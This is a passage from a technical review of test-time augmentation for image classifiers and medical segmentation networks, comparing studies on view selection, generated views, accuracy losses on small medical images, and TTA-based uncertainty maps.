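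To train the predictor, Kim and colleagues froze the classifier, ran it on all 12 versions of each training image and recorded the true losses. They trained the predictor to rank the versions by loss, using an approximation to Spearman's rank correlation, because selection needs only the order. The training images already have labels, so the method needs no new ones, but it needs 12 classifier passes for each training image and for each altered copy of it. At test time, the predictor added about 1 percent to the computation of a WideResNet pass on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it saves computation by working from a 64-pixel copy of the image.

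To handle damaged images, the researchers trained the predictor on images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and held back four other types for testing. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 with standard training. The corruption scores are the classifier's error relative to AlexNet's, so 100 would match AlexNet's error and lower is better.

| Views | Passes | Error, clean images | Score, 15 trained types | Score, 4 held-out types |
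|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre crop | 1 | 24.14% | 78.93 | 75.42 |
| Original and mirror image | 2 | 23.76% | 77.91 | 74.32 |
| Ten crops | 10 | 23.04% | 76.69 | 72.98 |
| Best predicted view | 1 | 24.14% | 75.52 | 74.29 |
| Two best predicted views | 2 | 24.10% | 75.00 | 73.61 |
| Two best, with mirror images | 4 | 23.74% | 74.00 | 72.59 |

On the trained types of corruption, one well-chosen view did better than ten crops with about a tenth of the computation. On the held-out types, the improvement was only a third as large, and ten crops did better than the two best predicted views. On clean images, choosing a view did not help. The predictor left about 75 percent of them unaltered, and the small gain in the last row is almost exactly what mirror images give without a predictor. With four views, Kim and colleagues measured a clean error of 23.44 percent for greedy policy search and 23.74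 percent for their own method.

The predictor's choices were sensible. It tended to blur or shrink noisy images and to sharpen or enlarge blurred ones, and it did so more often as the damage became more severe. But its ranking of the views correlated only weakly with the true ranking, averaging 0.30 on test images. The researchers say this weak correlation is why the method works best with one or two views.

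Kim and colleagues argue that there is much more to gain. If an oracle always chose the view with the lowest true loss, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with a stronger policy would rise from 77.6 to 87.6 percent on clean ImageNet images. That figure exaggerates the room for improvement because the oracle uses the true label, and a predictor that sees only the image can't be expected to come near it. The oracle is counted as correct on nearly every image that the classifier labels correctly in at least one of 12 versions, even by chance. If the classifier guessed at random between two classes, independently for each version, the oracle would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

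Anyone who knows which types of damage to expect could also train the classifier on them. Kim and colleagues compared this alternative with their method on CIFAR-100, using a WideResNet trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image. The averages over corruption types below are calculated from their figures for each type.

| Method | Error, clean images | Error, 15 trained types | Error, 4 held-out types |
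|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 23.3% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| AugMix, also trained on the 15 types | 25.2% | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| AugMix with best predicted view | 23.3% | 33.2% | 30.8% |

Loss prediction and retraining performed about equally on average on held-out corruption, although the researchers conclude that their method generalizes better. Retraining was clearly better on the trained types. Loss prediction has the advantage of leaving the classifier and its performance on clean images unchanged, so it suits a classifier that nobody can retrain or one used mostly on clean images. However, Kim and colleagues could not train a useful predictor for networks trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another.

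The same predictor can choose among ordinary crops. On clean ImageNet images, using one crop chosen from five was almost as accurate as averaging all five, and using two chosen crops was more accurate. This takes fewer forward passes, but averaging all five crops had lowered the error by only 0.23 points.

Shanmugam and colleagues had less success when they tried to predict, for each image, how far to mix the average prediction with the single-pass prediction. This did worse than their fixed learned weights in all experiments.

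### Repeated, selective and weighted versions

Chun, Lee and Kim (2022), in *Cyclic test time augmentation with entropy weight method*, used a loss predictor repeatedly. After one transformation, they run the predictor on the result and can select another, so a picture that is both tilted and noisy can receive two corrections. When the method produces several views, it gives more weight to those whose predicted probabilities are more concentrated, as measured by lower entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$. They report robust performance on corrupted images.

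Entropy weighting would strengthen the error on the first section's Image 2, where the wrong views were the more confident ones.

Kimura and Bondell's Bayesian approach infers the weights of the transformations from data and, like AugTTA, applies the same weights to every image. The gain in their digit experiment is small and noisy, so it is weak evidence that the added complexity is worthwhile.

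In *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions*, Enomoto, Busto and Eda (2022) blend many altered copies of an image into one and give it to the classifier without retraining it. Because the method averages images instead of predictions, the classifier runs only once, but errors can't average out across separate predictions. The method works only if the blended image is easier to recognize than the original.

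Another way to save computation is to use extra views only for some images, which is the aim of *Efficient improvement of classification accuracy via selective test-time augmentation*. If a rule gives nine extra views to one image in five, the classifier averages 2.8 passes per image instead of 10. A rule based on the classifier's uncertainty would still make most of the possible corrections, because averaging rarely overturns a very confident prediction, but it would not correct confident errors.

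### Views made by a generative model

Bai and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to make new pictures of the object in a photograph. Flips, crops and colour changes only rearrange what is already there. Their method slightly rotates, stretches and shifts the photograph, then adds noise that hides much of the detail. The model (Stable Diffusion 1.5) removes the noise, using the original photograph as a guide. The result should show the same kind of object in a different pose or with different details.

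The main tests used few-shot classification. The classifier gets one labelled example of each of five new classes and assigns a test image to the class whose example has the closest features, which are the numbers that the network computes from an image. Bai and colleagues averaged features rather than class probabilities across the original and generated images, giving the original half of the weight. On miniImagenet, a small benchmark drawn from ImageNet, three generated copies of each image raised the accuracy of a classifier called FEAT from 63.3 to 69.3 percent. On photographs of birds, two copies raised it from 51.1 to 61.6 percent.

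These gains come largely from copying the labelled examples as well as the test image. Bai and colleagues varied the two separately for ProtoNet, a simpler classifier, with margins of error of about 0.7 points:

| Copies of each labelled example | No copies of test image | 1 copy | 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.01% | 60.24% | 60.31% |
| 1 | 60.20% | 62.90% | 63.16% |
| 3 | 61.82% | 64.55% | 64.94% |

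Copying only the test image, which is what TTA does with an ordinary classifier, gained at most 0.3 points. Bai and colleagues attribute the weak results of one-sided copying to the mismatch between averaged features on one side and unaveraged features on the other. An ordinary classifier trained only on real photographs might have a similar problem with generated views, so the few-shot gains are poor evidence that such views would help it.

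Ordinary transformations did much worse than generated copies in this setting. With one copy of each labelled example and each test image, rotations, warps and colour changes lowered FEAT's accuracy to 57.9 percent, while a generated copy raised it to 67.1 percent. Without the original photograph to guide it, the generator produced images of other objects, and accuracy fell to 53.9 percent. Using another real photograph of the same class gave 78.0 percent, but finding one requires knowing the test image's class.

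Generating a copy took 0.92 seconds on an RTX A5000 graphics card at a noise level close to that of the main experiments, and 0.23 seconds with a faster solver. A small classifier typically needs only milliseconds per image. The method needs no labels beyond the few-shot examples, so almost the only extra requirement is computing time. The extra time may be acceptable when each new class has one labelled photograph and more are hard to get, but taking a second photograph of each class could well be cheaper.

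Bai and colleagues also generated views of only the test image for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it 3,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present and took a vote over its answers for the original and generated views. Two generated views raised accuracy from 78.8 to 79.6 percent, and four raised it to 81.1 percent. They used much less noise than in the few-shot tests, so the views stayed closer to the original. Visual contrastive decoding, which changes how the model chooses its words and generates no images, reached 80.9 percent accuracy and a higher F1 score (81.3 against 79.1), which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms.

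## When averaging lowers accuracy: the 2026 study of small medical images

Most of the losses described so far were small, such as the one-point drop on CIFAR-100 with Shanmugam and colleagues' 128 views. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) reports much larger ones. Medeiros tested four models on three sets of medical images, with 1 to 100 views per image. With 50 views, TTA lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifying tissue samples fell from 87.0 to 55.4 percent.

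The images come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical datasets shrunk to a common small size, here 28 by 28 pixels. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same three datasets at the same size and describes them as follows:

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Test images | Share of largest class |
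|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | Blood cells | 8 | 11,959 | 3,421 | 19.5% |
| DermaMNIST | Skin lesions | 7 | 7,007 | 2,005 | 67% |
| PathMNIST | Colorectal tissue | 9 | 89,996 | 7,180 | 14.3% |

Medeiros's models range from logistic regression, with about 21,000 parameters, to ResNet-18, with 11 million. On PathMNIST, averaging lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points, adding about 2,270 errors, so it must have turned at least 36 percent of the network's correct predictions into errors.

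The only gain was 1.6 points, or about 32 test images, for ResNet-18 on DermaMNIST. How strong this evidence is depends on how many predictions changed. If 100 predictions switched between right and wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 10, so a gain of 32 would be hard to attribute to chance. If 400 switched, chance would typically produce a net change of about 20, and the evidence would be weaker. The gain could also come from moving uncertain images into the largest class, which raises accuracy on this dataset even if the model then misses more of the rare lesions.

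DermaMNIST is also a weak test of the simpler models. Always predicting the largest class gives 67 percent accuracy, so a model that scores only slightly higher has little accuracy to lose from averaging.

### One transformed view or fifty

According to the study's abstract, the harm grows with the number of views, but the results section describes a sharp drop in accuracy with a single transformed view and a partial recovery as more are added. For log-loss, theory supports the results section, because Mattei and Garreau's result implies that expected log-loss can't rise as more random views from the same policy are averaged.

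Averaging more views can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and the model classifies a random view correctly 80 percent of the time on easy images and 30 percent of the time on hard ones. If 65 percent of the images are easy, accuracy rises from 62.5 percent with one view to 65 percent with a very large number. If only 55 percent are easy, accuracy falls from 57.5 to 55 percent. Compared with a single-pass accuracy of 87 percent on the original images, nearly all of the loss in both cases comes from using transformed images instead.

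When the average includes the original image, adding transformed copies can also increase the harm by reducing the original's weight. The original has half of the weight with one transformed copy and about 2 percent with 50. This fits Medeiros's finding that adding the original helps when there are few views.

Giving the original image a fixed weight prevents this dilution. In *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning*, Steppan and Hanke (2021) gave the original a weight of 0.4 and divided the rest among eight altered copies. Equal weights would have given the original 0.11. They report no comparison with a single pass, so their results don't show whether the extra weight helped.

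### Views the models had not seen in training

Medeiros trained the models on unaugmented images and attributes the drop in accuracy mainly to the mismatch between those images and the transformed ones used at test time. One ablation supports this explanation, since changes in colour and brightness reduced accuracy less than geometric transformations did, and geometric transformations alter a 28-pixel image considerably.

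Rotating a square image by 15 degrees leaves about 10 percent of the frame empty, and software often fills the empty corners with black. Rotation also blurs fine detail, because each new pixel blends several old ones. Shifting an image by half a pixel has the same effect. With linear interpolation, this shift turns a row of alternating black and white pixels entirely grey. In a 224-pixel version of the same picture, each stripe would be eight pixels wide and only its edges would change.

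According to the study, batch normalization also amplifies the mismatch. Suppose a signal inside the network had a mean of 10 and a spread of 2 during training. The normalization layer subtracts 10 and divides by 2, so its output has a mean of zero. If black corners and blurring lower the signal's mean to 7, the output averages −1.5, and the later layers receive values that were uncommon in training.

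Recomputing the mean and spread from the test views, a form of test-time adaptation, corrects this offset. In Medeiros's experiments, this helped on one dataset and hurt on another, so outdated statistics can't explain all of the accuracy losses. Recomputing can't restore blurred detail, and it can remove useful information. For example, if a signal is low because the test images contain fewer examples of one class, the correction hides that difference.

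Models without batch normalization lost accuracy too. For logistic regression, a short calculation suggests why. The model's score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, $z_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$. Averaging this score over N views gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_c(t_i(x)) = w_c \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i(x)\right) + b_c.$$

For a logistic regression, averaging the logits is the same as averaging the views pixel by pixel and classifying the resulting image once. With small shifts and rotations, that image is a blurred copy of the original. Averaging probabilities gives a similar result when the scores vary little between views. So a logistic regression trained on sharp images can lose accuracy even when no stored statistics are wrong.

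The mismatch explanation is plausible, but the experiment needs another control. Since AlexNet, researchers have usually trained classifiers with the flips and crops they later use for TTA. Medeiros trained the four models without them, which puts TTA at a disadvantage. Retraining the models with the test-time transformations and repeating the comparison would show how much of the loss comes from the mismatch. The study is also a single-author preprint on tiny images, so its largest losses are a poor guide to how TTA would affect an ordinary hospital classifier.

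### Better calibration with worse accuracy

Medeiros found that TTA raised ECE in some cases and lowered it in others. A low ECE doesn't imply a good classifier. For example, if averaging lowers a model's accuracy from 70 to 66 percent and its mean confidence from 85 to 68 percent, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 2.

When accuracy drops sharply, confidence must drop equally for the model to stay well calibrated. The ECE is always at least as large as the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence. ResNet-18's accuracy on PathMNIST was 55.4 percent, so a mean confidence of 75 percent would imply an ECE of at least 0.196.

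### When averaging is safe

The convexity result from the first section leads to a condition under which TTA can't increase expected log-loss. Let $L_0$ be the expected log-loss of the single-pass prediction, $L_i$ the expected log-loss on view $i$, and $J \ge 0$ the average amount by which combining the views improves on their mean log-loss. The expected log-loss of the average prediction is then

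$$L_{\text{TTA}} = L_0 + \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i - L_0\right) - J.$$

The term in brackets is the damage done by the transformations, and TTA lowers log-loss when $J$ is larger. If every transformation leaves the joint distribution of images and labels unchanged, each $L_i$ equals $L_0$ and the damage is zero. TTA then can't do worse than a single pass in expected log-loss, even if the model never saw a transformed image in training.

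Tissue samples probably come close to meeting this condition for flips and quarter turns. A slice of tissue has no natural upright position under the microscope, so its mirror image and quarter turns are about as likely to occur as the original. These operations also move whole pixels without blending them or leaving empty corners. A policy of only flips and quarter turns would therefore be a useful check on the PathMNIST result. If log-loss still rose sharply, a likely cause would be a programming error, such as scaling the pixel values differently for the views.

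The condition fails in two ways. The model may handle a transformed view badly even though the label is still correct, as with the mismatch in Medeiros's study. Training on similar views can reduce this problem. A transformation may also change the correct label, which further training can't fix.

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees, for example, produces a 9. A perfect digit classifier would label the original as a 6 and the rotated copy as a 9, so averaging the two predictions would give each digit a probability of 0.5. The same would happen with every 9, so the classifier could only guess between the two digits. Averaging would not affect a poor classifier that ignored the rotation.

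Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the type of image. *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs*, a 2026 study of dental X-rays, uses horizontal flips because the left and right sides of the jaw are broadly symmetric. A flipped chest X-ray, however, shows the heart on the wrong side, as in a recognized medical condition. The knowledge-distillation study mentioned above trains its skin and blood classifiers with flips and small rotations but leaves colours unchanged, because dermatologists use colour in diagnosis. According to the study, varying the colours can also help melanoma classifiers, so medical reasoning alone isn't enough to decide which transformations to use.

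### Tables encoded as images

Transformations can also severely lower accuracy when the image is an artificial encoding of data. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (Loza, Grijalva and colleagues, 2026) tested TTA on table rows converted into images, a conversion that lets researchers apply networks designed for photographs to financial or survey data. In several of these encodings, each column of the table has a fixed position in the image, and the brightness there represents the column's value.

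Loza and colleagues used six encoding methods and 25 TTA policies. They trained an EfficientNet-B0 on 64-pixel images to predict either whether a borrower would repay a home equity loan (the HELOC dataset) or whether a person would vote. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that differed from it. For voting, the training data excluded the southern United States, and the second test set contained only southern states.

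The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the voting data, most combinations of policy and encoding scored between 0.80 and 0.90. But for several encodings, the AUC fell to about 0.50 to 0.65 under centre cropping, shuffling the colour channels, or solarization, which inverts all bright pixels. It fell on both test sets, so these policies reduced performance even without a regional shift.

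Solarization, for example, destroys the meaning of the image by subtracting each pixel value above 128 from 255. A value of 200 becomes 55, while a value of 100 stays the same, so the person with the higher income could appear to have the lower one. A centre crop removes the columns near the edge and enlarges the rest, which moves their values to positions that held other columns during training.

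By the same reasoning, flips and rotations should also do damage, because they move one column's value into another's place. The paper's results section reports AUCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.85 for the geometric, structural and frequency policies on the voting data, with lower medians than for the other types, but its discussion lists flips and rotations among the most stable transformations. Both the reported numbers and the design of the encodings make that conclusion doubtful.

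Loza and colleagues conclude that TTA improves performance on shifted data, with the best results from policies that combine several moderate transformations. The evidence for a gain over a single pass is limited because the text gives no single-pass AUCs. Nine of the policies, including cropping and solarization, use only one transformed view and leave out the original. Unless the user combines several encodings, these policies have nothing to average, so their poor scores measure only the damage from the transformation.

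One policy with many views also did badly, with its AUC falling to between 0.50 and 0.65 for several encodings. Its 11 views were six changes to brightness, contrast or sharpness, three noisy copies and two crops. The low scores are hard to explain, because policies with similar views scored well. The HELOC results are even noisier. The network had only 2,220 training records, and the test set resembling them had 278.

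### Medical images at normal resolution

Studies that use larger medical images and train with augmentation have mostly found small gains from TTA. In *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cino, Distante and colleagues fine-tuned six convolutional networks on photographs of skin lesions, using random transformations during training. TTA raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the individual classes, by up to 0.3 percent. The best result was 97.58 percent, which left few errors to correct. That score probably reflects an easy test set. An ensemble from Steppan and Hanke reached only 63.4 percent on the hidden test images of a contest based on the same collection, although those images included an extra class of unfamiliar lesions.

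Aboshosha, Rehman and colleagues (2026) provide a more careful comparison in *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*. They trained seven networks on original and altered 224-pixel photographs to distinguish mpox from other skin conditions and healthy skin, then fine-tuned them on the originals only. They ran the saved networks on the same test images with and without 16-view TTA.

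| Model | F1, single pass | F1, 16 views | AUC, single pass | AUC, 16 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.8101 | 0.8159 | 0.9261 | 0.9284 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8053 | 0.8018 | 0.9171 | 0.9192 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.7795 | 0.8053 | 0.9182 | 0.9221 |
| Weighted ensemble of seven | 0.8246 | 0.8334 | 0.9365 | 0.9388 |

The AUC rose slightly for all four, while the F1 score of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell. F1 depends on the threshold at which the model diagnoses mpox, so averaging can lower it even if the ranking of patients improves. The changes are small compared with the variation between the five test groups, which contained only about 175 images each. The ensemble's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.043 across these groups.

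Training a network with augmentation doesn't guarantee that test-time augmentation (TTA) will improve its accuracy. Can and Aydin (2025), in *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification*, trained networks on dental X-rays with flips, shifts, zooms and rotations of up to 30 degrees, then used five flipped or rotated views at test time. ResNet-50's score rose from 0.781 to 0.812, but EfficientNet-V2M's fell from 0.619 to 0.575. Their system averages the features from the views and passes them to a separate classifier, so it isn't a direct test of averaging predictions. TTA raised accuracy from 95.4 to 96.3 percent in another configuration, which added measurements of image texture to the features of a network called Xception.

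Another drawback of extra views, seen in the panoramic X-ray study, is more false alarms. The study's system locates each lesion and pools the detections from three views instead of averaging class probabilities. At a confidence threshold of 0.30, this raised correct detections from 745 to 812 but false alarms from 255 to 497, so the share of detections that were correct fell from 74.5 to 62.0 percent. Average precision, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, still improved.

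None of these studies isolates the effect of resolution, because they differ from Medeiros's experiment in training augmentation, policies and networks as well as image size. Any of these differences could explain the better results. Hekler and colleagues' earlier gain of 1.8 points on skin images is hard to compare with Medeiros's results for the same reason. Testing MedMNIST images at several sizes, with and without augmented training, would separate the effects of image size and training augmentation, two of the main explanations.

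A user can avoid large losses in accuracy by comparing TTA with a single pass on labelled images that were not used for training. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, a 2026 study of bone lesions, does this separately in each of five cross-validation folds. It chooses between a single pass and the average prediction over the original X-ray, its mirror image and rotations of 5 degrees in either direction. It bases the choice on balanced accuracy on a held-out validation set and does not use the test images.

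Confirming a small gain from TTA takes far more labelled images than detecting a large loss. A loss like ResNet-18's on PathMNIST would be obvious from 100 labelled images. But if TTA changed whether the prediction was right on 2 percent of images and raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, we would need about 9,000 labelled images for that gain to be twice its standard error. That is more than ten times the 876 original photographs in the mpox study.

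## Disagreement between copies as an uncertainty map: medical image segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, or every voxel (a 3D pixel) of a scan. Doctors use these networks to outline tumours and organs. An outline can be right in most places and wrong in a few, so one confidence value for the whole scan is little help to someone checking it. TTA can give a value for each pixel, because the views may agree in the middle of an organ and disagree along part of its edge. Researchers use this disagreement as a map of where the segmentation may be wrong.

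### Undoing the transformation

TTA needs an extra step in segmentation. In the mirror image of a scan, the tumour is on the other side, and the network's output shows it there. Averaging that output directly with the output for the original would combine predictions for different places. The software therefore flips the output back first. In a scan 256 pixels wide, column 100 of the original becomes column 157 of the mirror image, so the prediction for column 157 returns to column 100. If $f$ is the network and $t_i^{-1}$ undoes transformation $t_i$, the average prediction at pixel $j$ is

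$$\bar p_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[t_i^{-1}\bigl(f(t_i(x))\bigr)\bigr]_j .$$

In segmentation, transformations that blur the image, such as small rotations, cause blurring twice, once when the software transforms the image and again when it reverses the transformation on the output.

Suppose that after this step, four views give one pixel tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The average is 0.65, so the final label is "tumour". The uncertainty of that label can be measured by the entropy of the average prediction, which is 0.647 here, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. Another method gives each view one vote and computes the entropy of the vote shares. With three votes for tumour and one for background, the entropy is 0.562. Repeating either calculation at every pixel produces the uncertainty map.

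### A model of how the scan arose

Ayhan and Berens proposed TTA as a measure of uncertainty for classification in 2018, using photographs of the back of the eye. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, extended the idea to segmentation and gave it a mathematical basis. They treat the observed scan $X$ as a transformed and noisy version of a hidden image $X_0$:

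$$X = \mathcal{T}_\beta(X_0) + e.$$

Here $\beta$ describes the flip, rotation and scale, and $e$ is noise. The actual values are unknown, so the method draws random ones, reverses them to get a possible hidden image, runs the network on that image and transforms the output back to match the scan:

$$y_n = \mathcal{T}_{\beta_n}\Bigl(f\bigl(\mathcal{T}_{\beta_n}^{-1}(X - e_n)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The majority label over $N$ draws is the final prediction at each pixel, and the entropy of the votes is its uncertainty.

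In practice, the model is mainly useful for choosing an augmentation policy. A fetus can lie at any angle in the scanner, so for fetal brains Wang and colleagues drew rotations evenly from the full circle. They flipped the image along each axis with a probability of one half and drew scales from 0.8 to 1.2. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to images with a standard deviation of about 1. They estimated this noise level by smoothing a scan and measuring how much its variation fell.

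In practice, the method is ordinary TTA with random views. It draws from the same distributions for every scan, so it doesn't infer how a particular scan arose. Subtracting random zero-mean noise also makes an image noisier, just as adding it would.

### Fetal brains and brain tumours

Wang and colleagues compared TTA with test-time dropout, which randomly varies the network instead of the image. They trained networks to outline the brain in MRI slices from 40 fetuses and tested them on 1,180 slices from 16 others, with 20 predictions per slice. They also trained networks to outline brain tumours in three-dimensional MRI scans and tested them on 50 patients, with 40 predictions per scan. Accuracy stopped improving at about those numbers of predictions.

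The table gives the Dice score, which measures how much the network's outline overlaps with the radiologists' outline. It equals twice the number of pixels that both marked, divided by the number the network marked plus the number the radiologists marked. If each marked 100 pixels and 90 were the same, the score would be 90 percent. All the networks in the table were trained with augmentation and dropout.

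| Task | Network | Single pass | Dropout | TTA | TTA and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal brain | FCN | 92.03 | 92.08 | 92.79 | 92.85 |
| Fetal brain | U-Net | 91.93 | 92.00 | 92.88 | 92.90 |
| Fetal brain | P-Net | 91.98 | 92.01 | 93.05 | 93.14 |
| Brain tumour | W-Net | 88.76 | 88.92 | 90.07 | 90.35 |
| Brain tumour | 3D U-Net | 88.43 | 88.52 | 89.41 | 89.60 |
| Brain tumour | V-Net | 87.44 | 87.56 | 88.38 | 88.57 |

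TTA raised the score by 0.8 to 1.3 points, while dropout never raised it by more than 0.2. The average distance between the predicted and true outlines also shrank, from 2.12 to 1.70 millimetres for the fetal U-Net and from 1.82 to 1.45 for the tumour U-Net.

Networks trained without augmentation gained slightly more, 0.9 to 1.4 points, so a lack of augmentation in training doesn't by itself make TTA harmful. But classifiers trained without augmentation in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* mostly lost accuracy. The MRI scans had far more detail than that paper's 28-pixel images, which may be why they tolerated rotation better.

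The uncertainty maps also differed. Dropout mostly marked pixels along the predicted border. In some scans, the network had included a large area of healthy tissue or missed part of a tumour, and dropout showed little uncertainty there. TTA marked more of these areas as uncertain. For fetal brains, the error rate rose steeply even at low levels of dropout uncertainty, so many pixels that seemed safe were wrong. It rose more slowly with TTA. For tumours, the error rate hardly changed once dropout uncertainty exceeded 0.2. Wang and colleagues show these patterns as curves but give no overall rate of confident errors, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

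They also calculated one uncertainty value for each whole structure by dividing the standard deviation of its volume across predictions by the mean volume. Predicted tumour volumes of 18, 20 and 22 millilitres, for example, give a value of about 0.08. This uncertainty value rose as the Dice score fell, and its range was wider with TTA than with dropout.

### Cell nuclei and mirrored scans

A smaller set of views also improved segmentation of cell nuclei in microscope images. *Test-time augmentation for deep learning-based cell segmentation on microscopy images* (Moshkov, Mathe and colleagues, 2020) used six views: the original, two mirror images, and rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It tested U-Net, which separates nuclei from background, and Mask R-CNN, which outlines each nucleus as a separate object.

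Averaging is harder with separate objects, because the software has to match their outlines across views. Moshkov and colleagues matched two outlines if their overlap was at least half of the area they covered together. They kept objects that appeared in most views and settled each outline by a vote at every pixel. This can remove a false object that appears in only one view, or restore a real one that the network missed in the original image. The panoramic X-ray study in the previous section instead pooled the detections from all its views, which added many false alarms.

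TTA raised Mask R-CNN's average score by 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised the best score on the test images of a 2018 nucleus-finding contest from 0.633 to 0.644. The contest's winner and runner-up were 0.017 apart. Most of the changes were at cell borders, and results for some images got slightly worse.

*Author Correction* (Moshkov, Mathe and colleagues, 2021) replaced incorrect U-Net scores in the original article. In the corrected results, TTA helped on tissue images at almost every stage of training. On fluorescence images, it slightly worsened the results during the first 50 to 100 of 200 passes through the training data and helped after that. A partly trained network probably handles the altered views less well, so its gain from TTA may be a poor guide to the gain after full training.

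Moshkov and colleagues recommended TTA mainly where a single prediction takes little computation. Three-dimensional scans take more. nnU-Net, a widely used program that sets up and trains a segmentation network for each new dataset, averages over mirror images by default. Each axis can be flipped or not, so a flat image needs four passes and a three-dimensional scan needs eight. Many users also average the five networks from cross-validation, which brings the total for a three-dimensional scan to 40. Switching off mirroring cuts this to an eighth, usually with a small loss in accuracy. Left-right mirroring is also unsuitable for some tasks, such as telling the left kidney from the right, because a mirrored left kidney looks like a right one.

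### Uncertainty from the data or from the model

The titles of Wang and colleagues' paper and Ayhan and Berens's paper both describe what TTA measures as aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. If a scan is too blurred to show where a tumour ends, no amount of training will reveal the edge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and more training examples can reduce it. A hospital can respond to aleatoric uncertainty by repeating the scan or asking a second doctor, and to epistemic uncertainty by collecting more training scans of the same kind.

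A perfectly invariant network shows the problem with calling disagreement between copies aleatoric. In segmentation, such a network's outputs match once the software undoes the transformations. If a scan is badly blurred, the network might give a pixel a tumour probability of 0.55 on every view, so the copies agree even though the pixel is ambiguous. The table compares this pixel with the earlier one.

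| | Earlier pixel | Blurred pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of tumour on four views | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.55 on each |
| Entropy of the votes | 0.562 | 0 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.647 | 0.688 |
| Mean entropy of the single views | 0.484 | 0.688 |
| Difference between the last two | 0.163 | 0 |

All four views predict tumour for the blurred pixel, so Wang and colleagues' measure is zero even though the image barely favours either label. The entropy of the average prediction is high, but a single pass would give equally high entropy. Disagreement between views therefore requires a failure of invariance in the network, which training can reduce.

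The last row of the table is the mutual information between the label and the choice of view. It measures how much the views disagree, excluding the uncertainty within each view. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, argue that this disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. They start from a network trained to be perfectly invariant on its training images, so that the mutual information on those images is zero. If the views of a new image disagree, that image must differ from the training data. Adding it to the training set and retraining would remove the disagreement, so more data can reduce this uncertainty. They use the remaining part, the mean entropy of the single views, to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

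This division also applies to Wang and colleagues' vote entropy. Each vote is a definite label with no entropy, so the mean entropy of the single views is zero and the vote entropy is entirely mutual information. By Kahl and colleagues' argument, this 2019 measure was therefore epistemic. They note that Hu and colleagues had already linked TTA to epistemic uncertainty in 2019, also without testing the claim.

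Wang and colleagues could reply that, in their model of how the scan arose, the patient's position and the scanner's noise are chance properties of the image. The network's weights are the same for every view, so any variation in the output comes from the input. They observed that, away from borders, these transformations affected the output more than dropout's changes to the network did. But this only shows which kind of change had the larger effect on their networks, and an ideal network would not respond to rotation at all.

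The reply is stronger for noise, because disagreement between noisy copies can reflect real ambiguity in the scan. A flip loses no information, so it shouldn't affect the answer, but noise can hide a faint edge or create a false one. Even an ideal network should sometimes change its prediction when the noise changes, most often where the evidence is weak. Wang and colleagues combined noise with flips, rotations and scaling, so their maps probably mix both kinds of uncertainty. The documentation of MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, doesn't address the dispute and recommends TTA both for computing uncertainty and for observing how the network depends on the transformations.

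### Testing the two explanations

Wang and colleagues had one reference outline per image, so they couldn't check whether the networks were uncertain where experts disagreed. Kahl and colleagues used lung CT scans in which four radiologists had each outlined the same nodules. A map of aleatoric uncertainty should have high values where the radiologists' outlines differ, and a map of epistemic uncertainty should have high values on unfamiliar images. They therefore trained networks on some kinds of nodule and tested whether uncertainty separated those from other kinds. They trained one network only on solid or partly solid nodules and added non-solid ones for testing, and trained another only on benign nodules and added malignant ones for testing.

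They also tested two easier cases. The first used artificial spheres with blurred borders, labeled by three simulated raters. The second used street scenes from a video game as familiar images and photographs of real streets as unfamiliar ones, with some labels swapped at random to create ambiguity.

The correlation in the table is between the uncertainty map and the map of disagreement between raters. The AUC measures how well uncertainty separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with each image scored by its most uncertain patch.

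| Data | Correlation, mean entropy | Correlation, mutual information | AUC, mean entropy | AUC, mutual information | AUC, mutual information of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Nodules, new texture | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Nodules, malignant | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Street scenes | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

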